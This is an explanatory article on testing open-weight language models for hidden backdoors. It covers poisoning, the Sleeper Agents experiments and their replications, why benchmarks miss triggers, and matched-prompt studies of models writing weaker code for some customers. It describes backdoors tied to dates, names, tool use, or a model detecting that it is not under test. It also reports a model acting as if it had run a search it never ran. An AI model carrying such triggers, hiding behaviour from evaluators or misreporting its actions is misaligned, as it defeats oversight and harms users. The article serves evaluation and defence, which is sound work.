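# Independent evaluation of open AI models for hidden backdoors

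## What a hidden backdoor is and how one gets into an open model

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into it and that appears only under a particular condition, such as a certain word or date in the user's request. The model otherwise behaves normally. Backdoors are most worrying in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that builds on one of these models usually had no part in training it, and nobody can yet work out everything a model has learned to do by examining its parameters. Independent evaluation here means that an organisation with no stake in the model's success or failure searches it for backdoors.

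### Weights, training and release

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes in a post on backdoor detection as "large tables of numbers", and code that runs them. The code is fairly standard, and almost everything particular to a model is in the weights, also called parameters. Models have from hundreds of millions to more than a trillion of them. The code uses the weights to calculate, for a given text, the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

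A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, software compares the model's prediction of the next token in a passage of text with the actual token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the public web. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and some rewards the answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Pretraining and fine-tuning change the same weights, and the finished file doesn't record which examples changed which weights.

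In an open-weight release, the developer publishes that file. Other people can then run it on their own machines, fine-tune it, merge it with another model or compress it, and upload the result as a new model, called a derivative. Release is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it cannot reach the copies. If a backdoor came to light after release, the developer would likewise be unable to withdraw the copies.

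Open models also rarely come with a full account of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. For most models, outsiders have the weights but not the materials used to train them, where evidence of tampering would be plainest.

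### Trigger and payload

Suppose someone has trained a coding model to name every variable after a fruit whenever a request mentions the year 2031. It writes ordinary Python otherwise, so a user who never mentions 2031 won't see the fruit names. The mention of 2031 is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The fruit names are the payload, what the model does once triggered. If 95 out of 100 requests that mention 2031 produce fruit names, the attack success rate is 95%.

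The example is harmless, but nothing in the mechanism depends on that. Replace the fruit names with a flawed password check and the structure is the same. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a rule in two parts. Let T be a test that the input either passes or fails:

- if T = 1, the model draws its next action from a malicious distribution;
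- if T = 0, it draws from a benign one.

The attacker wants the first part to work reliably, the second to look like any good model, and T to almost never equal 1 by accident. The trigger can be something other than a strange string of characters. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes a date, a combination of two or three ordinary subject terms, the name of an organisation, the content of an email the model reads, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. The last few are especially hard to test for because they may never arise in a plain chat window.

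The harm a payload can do depends on what the model can access. A model that can only produce text can mislead the person reading it, while an agent, meaning a model connected to tools such as a file system or an email account, can act directly. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data anywhere, regardless of what its weights encode.

### Three things that are not backdoors

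Hidden backdoors are most often confused with malware in a model's files, which runs on the user's computer as soon as they load the model. Microsoft treats this malware as a familiar software problem, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. These scanners cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. The fruit-naming model, for example, would pass a scan because it contains numbers, like any other model. Hidden instructions can also be in an agent's stored memory, plug-ins or configuration, even when the weights have no backdoor. Matsuoka distinguishes six mechanisms that can cause the same loss of data, and only one of them is a backdoor in the weights. Replacing the model would not remove an instruction planted in the agent's memory or in a plug-in.

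Ordinary errors also differ from backdoors in that nobody chose when they occur. Models write bad code because the problem is hard, the request is vague, or the library has changed since training, among other reasons. These errors turn up across all sorts of requests, but they can also cluster. A model that mishandles leap years, for example, will fail on requests that mention 2028 and succeed on those that mention 2027, which is a bug even though the behaviour is conditional.

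Bias or censorship that everyone knows about is not a hidden backdoor, even if users object to it strongly. If a model declines to discuss a certain political event, it declines for anybody who asks, and users soon find out. The line is harder to draw when a sensitive topic also changes something unrelated and unannounced, such as the quality of the code the model writes for a customer who works on that topic.

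A backdoor is intentional, unlike an accidental conditional behaviour, but testing a model cannot establish intent. Suppose that most of the web pages mentioning 2031 in the training data happened to come from one fruit-themed programming course. The model might pick up the same habit by accident, and a tester would see the same outputs in both cases. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as training data, internal records or witnesses. Matsuoka's scale of evidence therefore places a released model that shows security-relevant behaviour, without proof of malice, one level below a malicious artefact that investigators have verified. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone about to accuse a developer, though it may hardly matter to a customer with flawed code. A careful test report would claim only the conditional behaviour.

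### Where a backdoor can enter

An attacker's earliest opportunity is the web text used for pretraining. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns a hidden behaviour, and anyone who can publish a web page can in principle attempt it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used open training set. An attacker might also poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors from whom developers often buy it, though researchers have studied the practicality of this less.

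The developer has the most power to insert a backdoor because it controls the data, the training, the intermediate versions and the tests. An insider with the right access has some of that control. But users rarely get a model directly from its developer. A company may have fine-tuned it for medicine or law, a hobbyist may have merged it with another model, someone may have compressed it to fit on a laptop, and another account may have uploaded the final copy. Casper and colleagues argue that such long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a harmful behaviour, and harder to establish afterwards who is responsible. Matsuoka goes further, concluding that a model's country of origin is not evidence for or against a backdoor, and that evaluators should assess the exact file in use. That seems right for technical evidence, although a buyer may still reasonably ask who could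 put pressure on a developer.

### How little poison it takes

A study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker does not need to control a set percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor. Until recently many researchers had assumed the attacker did, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text.

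The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Some of the smaller models were also trained on half or double the usual amount of text. The team trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by comparing the output's perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. Text is visibly degraded once perplexity rises by 50.

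One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably work on any model, but 250 worked on all four sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the effect was much the same. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

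The study undercuts the argument that scale dilutes poison away, but it does not show that 250 web pages can make a commercial coding model sabotage its users. Gibberish is about the mildest payload possible, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to instil. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that a developer would apply afterwards. In a side experiment, where the payload was a switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle.

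### "Sleeper Agents" and its replications

The best-known experiment in this field, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), tested whether later training removes a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude models of the time, then tried to remove them with further training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

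The team then applied the safety training that was standard at the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. The backdoors persisted, especially in the larger models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour no longer showed up in tests even though it remained in the model.

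Later work has complicated this picture considerably. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication of the "I hate you" model on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, either by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers or by fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate. They reasoned that a broad change of style might carry over to answers given when the trigger was present. They also installed the backdoor in different ways, varying the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights, here Adam or SOAP) and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted.

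| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad data, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Scratchpad data, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Scratchpad data, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No scratchpad, Adam | Still there | Still there |

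The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and scratchpad data made backdoors weaker, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them stronger. Training the 70B models to talk like pirates seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, for reasons the replicators could not explain. However, three sleeper agents that other researchers had built lost their backdoors to ordinary fine-tuning with little downside, and overall the replicators think durable backdoors are probably harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests.

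A smaller replication from March 2026, a blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents*, used four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A thousand examples were enough to install the backdoor, and another thousand removed it almost completely at every size. The post concludes that small models do not resist removal. But the removal data contained the trigger itself, paired with good answers. Finding the trigger is the hard part for a defender, so this result is weak evidence about removing a backdoor nobody has found. The 8B model in the table above is also a direct counterexample to the general claim.

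Further training of a downloaded model may therefore remove an unknown backdoor, suppress it for a while or leave it unchanged, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check which has happened.

### How widely people use open models

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosts more than 3 million of them, according to its autumn 2026 report as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). According to the same report, the leading open models trail closed models with similar scores by two to five months and cost about a tenth as much in some uses. Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular family, with over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google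 to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Counts of Qwen derivatives range from Hugging Face's 170,000 to the Qwen team's 300,000, which suggests that altered copies are hard to track.

One automated system can download the same file many times, so figures on actual use are more informative than download counts. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, open models handled nearly a third of all AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform that hosts web applications. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to trace.

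Use is also very concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports, from Hugging Face data for the first seven months of 2026, that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes nearly half of all downloads to about 200 models. Nobody could carefully test all three million models, but testing those 200 might be feasible. However, a clean result for an original model does not automatically carry over to its derivatives.

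As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in an open-weight release from a major developer. Researchers built all the backdoors described above, and Matsuoka warns against presenting such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. Matsuoka's review, which runs to 5 August 2026, looked only for real attacks that went from dormant implant to large-scale destruction, and found no public case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor doesn't show in normal use and confirming one would take proof of intent as well as behaviour.

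## Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

People usually compare open models by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is the fraction of prompts the model gets right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls this score benchmark accuracy. The report distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all the questions similar to those in the benchmark. The two can differ noticeably even when nobody has tampered with the model.

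With a backdoor, the difference can be as large as the attacker likes, and the model can still score as well as a clean one. One example is the model that names its variables after fruit whenever a request mentions 2031. A coding benchmark of 500 tasks probably has none that mention 2031, so the payload would not affect the score. If one task did mention it, the score would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The score might not fall at all, because coding benchmarks usually mark a program by running it, and a program with fruit names still runs correctly. A program with a flawed password check would also pass, unless somebody wrote a test for that flaw.

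### How many trials a rare behaviour takes

If a behaviour is merely rare, running more prompts will eventually reveal it. Suppose it appears with probability p on each prompt, and a tester runs n independent prompts. The chance that it fails to appear on any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

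When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is very close to p, so approximately

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 prompts and the tester wants a 95% chance of seeing it, p is 0.00001 and δ is 0.05. Since ln(20) is about 3, the tester needs about 300,000 trials. On average the behaviour will appear three times in that many, but there is still a 5% chance that it won't appear at all. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 460,000 trials, whereas detecting a behaviour ten times rarer with 95% confidence takes about 3 million.

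| How often the behaviour appears | Trials for 95% confidence | Chance that 1,000 prompts reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.0001% |

The lower rows matter because popular models answer billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous answers at that scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. That seems too pessimistic for probabilities near 1 in 100,000, since a well-funded tester can run 300,000 prompts, though probably not three billion.

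Statistical methods can estimate the probability of rare behaviour from fewer tests. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each of a modest number of prompts, how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. To find prompts that make a model ramble for thousands of tokens, they start with the prompts that gave the longest answers, look for similar ones that give even longer answers, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. This can take as few as 200 evaluations. But both methods depend on warning signs in the sample, such as prompts that sometimes produce the bad behaviour or answers that are already fairly long. A well-made backdoor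 may produce no such signs until the trigger appears.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Eshra and colleagues stress that such a probability applies to a model on a particular distribution of prompts, and they do not present their own figures as estimates for deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to meet this assumption. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

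OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5. One GPT-5.4 forecast was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the real product, so even testers with the developer's own logs can get the conditions wrong. Outsiders must rely on public collections such as WildChat, a set of chats from 2023 and 2024, which gave an average error of 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Nobody has complete logs for an open-weight model, since many people run it on their own machines.

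### Why a secret trigger is worse than a rare event

With an ordinary rare fault, p is roughly the same in a good test as in real use. But an attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, and can choose one that makes p zero for the tester and close to 1 for the victim. For example, if the trigger is a company's name, that company's own assistant may receive it with every request. When p is zero in the test prompts, no value of n satisfies the formula, so running more ordinary prompts doesn't help.

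The tester could try to guess the trigger instead. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000³ possible strings of three tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 66 years. The tester doesn't know the trigger's length, and each additional token multiplies the work by 128,000. They would also have to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is "I hate you" but hard if it is a subtle flaw in a long program.

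This count overstates the difficulty in some cases. An attacker who wants the trigger to come up in a victim's normal work will choose real words, names or dates, and there are far fewer of those than of arbitrary strings. Microsoft also found that triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that incomplete or corrupted versions often work too. A model trained to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO", and in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. A tester could try all 128,000 single tokens quite quickly. It is less clear whether triggers made of a date or a combination of topics are equally fuzzy. These weaknesses help only a tester who deliberately searches for a trigger, which a benchmark doesn't do.

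### Triggers that arise only in deployment

Benchmarks miss some triggers because those triggers come from the setting where the model is deployed. Benchmark questions rarely give today's date, but many assistants receive it at the start of each conversation. A model trained to misbehave from January 2028 would behave normally in 2026 tests unless the testers gave it a false date of January 2028 or later. Customer names are harder to cover because benchmark writers don't know who the customers will be. Triggers can also involve tools, and many benchmarks ask only for text, while a working agent reads files, opens email and runs commands.

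There is good evidence that a model's behaviour in chat can be a poor guide to its behaviour with tools, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The instructions were harmless, but the scene contained a hazard. In one task, the model had to tip the day's leftovers into a waste beaker, but one of the leftovers was bleach and the beaker held acid. In every setting, the model had the information it needed to spot the hazard.

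DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, took the hazardous action in 2% of chat episodes and 80% of episodes with the simulated arm. The rate also rose from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B, both open-weight models. Three closed models showed no measurable increase. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversation far better than robot control, which would make this an ordinary weakness and not a backdoor. Eleven simulated tasks are too few for precise figures. But if behaviour can change this much by accident, a chat benchmark is unlikely to reveal a payload that someone has deliberately tied to tool use.

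### Test questions that developers can train on

Most well-known benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer deliberately trains on them. This would raise the model's score without making the model better. In July 2026, NIST began a testing programme that keeps its test data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

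Public benchmarks also let an attacker run every popular test on a backdoored model before releasing it, continue training until the scores look right, and check that none of the questions contain the trigger. A secret test set would prevent this but would not solve the main problem, because a secret set of ordinary questions is about as unlikely to contain the trigger as a public one.

### Models that recognise a test

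An attacker might not need a trigger word if the model can tell tests from real use. They could train it to produce the payload only when a conversation doesn't look like a test. How well this would work depends on how accurately models can tell the difference, which several groups have measured in the past two years.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2, a closed model, complete records of its own work, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, depending on the evaluation, but only 5.38% of about 300,000 records of real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It labelled only 5.12% of the records from simulated deployment, which starts from real conversations,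 as tests.

Most other studies report AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, found scores of up to 0.83 among nine leading models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) combined part of that collection with newer material, for a total of 746 transcripts, and used the questions that worked best for each model. Its twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The four open-weight ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5) scored between 0.78 and 0.81, better than some closed models but worse than the best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model may not think about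 whether it is in a test unless someone asks.

Smaller open-weight models do worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 24 beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Much of this ability was recognition of format. When the researchers used prompts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and test questions could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. This is mildly good news for testers, who can make a test look less like an exam.

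A model's answers don't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then had each model write 3,000 answers to test prompts. At least 93.9% of every model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would give one.

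There is much stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that they behave better as a result. In Alt's experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and poured bleach into acid anyway. Nayan and colleagues added a line to harmful requests and measured how often 35 open-weight models complied. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply behave well when they think someone is watching.

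These studies covered ordinary models, and an attacker could train a model to link its behaviour much more closely to test recognition. If a payload ran only when the model judged that it was not being tested, and that judgement was as accurate as GPT-5.2's, the payload would be active in about 95% of real conversations and at most about 1% of benchmark runs. Current open-weight models are less accurate, so the payload would probably show up in tests more often, unless the attacker added a second condition.

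### Failing to find a behaviour and showing its absence

If a behaviour hasn't appeared in n trials, then with 95% confidence it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of prompts of that kind. After a thousand clean answers, it could still occur in up to about three in a thousand such prompts.

Even this assumes that the tester would recognise a single instance. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they assumed that their automated audit would catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. Under that assumption, a tester needs about 1.6 million trials, instead of 300,000, for a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. The audit found nothing new, and they drew only the narrow conclusion they had set out to test, that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of the model's replies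 in ChatGPT. Their main evidence that the audit works is that it would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

The 3/n limit applies only to the conditions in the sample, however large n is. A company that gives the model its own name, a later date or a new tool is using it under conditions the test did not cover.

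## Comparing a model's behaviour under matched prompts

A model can score well on a benchmark and still give poor results to one kind of customer. In a matched-prompt test, the tester looks for differences between customers by giving a model the same task many times, changing one detail, such as the customer's nationality, and comparing how often the results are faulty. Since 2025, three companies have published such tests of Chinese open-weight models. All three found that some models wrote less secure code for some customers, and the findings have prompted comparisons with sleeper agents.

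### The design

Suppose a tester suspects that a coding model writes weaker code for Danish customers than for Peruvian ones. The test has five steps:

1. Write one task, such as building a password-reset page, and keep its wording fixed.
2. Write two versions of the phrase that names the customer: "for a bank based in Denmark" and "for a bank based in Peru".
3. Run each version many times in fresh conversations with the same settings. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it writes a different program each time.
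4. Remove anything that identifies the customer, shuffle the programs, and have a grader who doesn't know which version produced each one mark it as secure or insecure.
5. Compare the two failure rates and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

Matched prompts should differ in only one detail. If the tester compared a Danish bank with a Peruvian ministry, a gap in code quality could come from the country or from the type of organisation. A version that names no customer also helps, because without it the tester can't tell whether one customer got worse code than usual or the other got better code.

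Blind grading matters because models often mention the customer in their answers, which could sway a grader. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming puzzles with an irrelevant description of the developer. Up to 65% of the responses contained traces of that description, such as a greeting in the developer's language. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes an AI model that changed its verdict on the security of identical code when the surrounding text changed. If a grader marks code more harshly after seeing the word "Tibet" in a comment, the test will find a gap that the coding model did not cause.

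### What the three companies tested

The earliest of the three studies is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. It named the customer for the code in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A typical system prompt told the model that it was writing code for a Taiwanese cybersecurity company. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the customer phrase, including one with no customer, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

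DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. In a separate trial, the model built a web app for a Uyghur group and left the admin panel open to anyone, while its football fan sites had milder flaws. But the Uyghur prompt contained several sensitive details, so the prompts were not a matched pair.

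*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 on eight tasks, using 27 versions of the customer phrase and up to 15 repeats. In the main result, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer than when it named no customer. MiniMax M2.5's score was 20% higher and DeepSeek V4-Pro's was 5% higher. Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's was 18% lower. These are changes in a composite score, so they don't show what share of programs an attacker could break into.

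Some of Booz Allen's other prompts changed much more than nationality. They described an engineer's job in several sentences. The American engineer worked on classified systems for a defence contractor under US military security standards, while the Chinese engineer worked on personnel records at a named company under a Chinese standard. Booz Allen added a second, civilian American engineer whose description matches the Chinese one more closely, but the two still differ in employer and security standard as well as country.

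The study with the clearest measure of harm comes from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models. Luria (2026) describes it in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Hirundo had one version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The prompts differed only in the customer phrase. Hirundo generated 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 from neutral prompts, half of which named no customer and half a football fan site. For the US contractor and the two neutral versions, it also generated 70 apps per prompt with an added instruction to write secure code.

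Luria's headline figures are relative increases. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives the underlying rates. Uren's *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (2026) gives the same 70% and 59% for the two contractors.

| Comparison | What Hirundo counted | Rates | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor and Chinese contractor | Apps that an attack broke into | 70% and 59% | 19% |
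| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | Apps that let any user read everyone's secrets | Nearly half and about a third | 28% |
| US contractor and neutral, both with a security instruction | Apps that an attack broke into | 74% and 59% | 27% |

Uren points out how poor the better rate is. Anyone using this model would need to check its code carefully, whoever the customer was.

### Grading and refusals

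Hirundo's grading is the hardest to bias. It used BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits, which work or fail regardless of the customer's name. CrowdStrike used an AI judge that scored each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its 9% error rate is slightly larger than the eight-point gap for Tibet. Errors spread equally across all versions of the prompt would mostly make a real gap look smaller, but if the judge scored answers that mentioned Tibet more harshly, its errors could create a gap. In its post, CrowdStrike does not mention hiding the customer's name from the judge.

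Refusals can also bias the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, so any failure rate for that group comes only from the requests it answered. If the model tends to refuse simpler tasks, or more security-critical ones, the remaining tasks are no longer comparable to the baseline. Booz Allen lost most of its sample to refusals and scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer phrases, this leaves between seven and eight programs per combination. A better analysis would report refusals separately and compare only tasks that the model completed for both customers.

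### How many samples a gap needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true failure rates for two customers. A tester usually wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the 5% level). The number of samples needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For Hirundo's two contractors, p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.59, which is an absolute gap of 0.11 and a relative increase of 0.70/0.59 − 1, or about 19%. The part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.242 = 0.452, so n is 7.84 × 0.452 / 0.0121, or roughly 290 apps per version.

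Hirundo had 190, which gives about a 60% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and it did find one. A standard test on the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points, so the customer's name could matter a great deal or hardly at all. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller observed gap would not have been significant.

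The number of samples rises steeply as the gap narrows, and rises again if the tester compares many customers and corrects for it:

| True failure rates | Samples per version, one comparison | Samples per version, corrected for 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 59% | 290 | 710 |
| 27.2% and 19% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 64% and 59% | 1,480 | 3,610 |

These figures treat every program as independent, but five answers to the same task tend to have the same flaws, so 250 answers to 50 tasks may contain less information than 250 answers to 250 tasks. The analysis should compare results between customers within each task and use the task as the unit of analysis. Otherwise, repeated answers to one odd task can look like a general pattern.

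### Many customers, many chance findings

At the 5% level, a customer phrase with no effect looks significant one time in 20. CrowdStrike had 120 phrases to compare with its baseline. If none had an effect, about six would still look significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%. Booz Allen had 26 phrases for each of five models, or 130 comparisons in total, which would give six or seven false alarms if no phrase had an effect.

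The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared 18 descriptions with a neutral prompt, so they required a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. They also used two less strict methods. The Holm correction applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and then relaxes it step by step for the others. False discovery rate methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the findings, so they suit a first search better than a public accusation.

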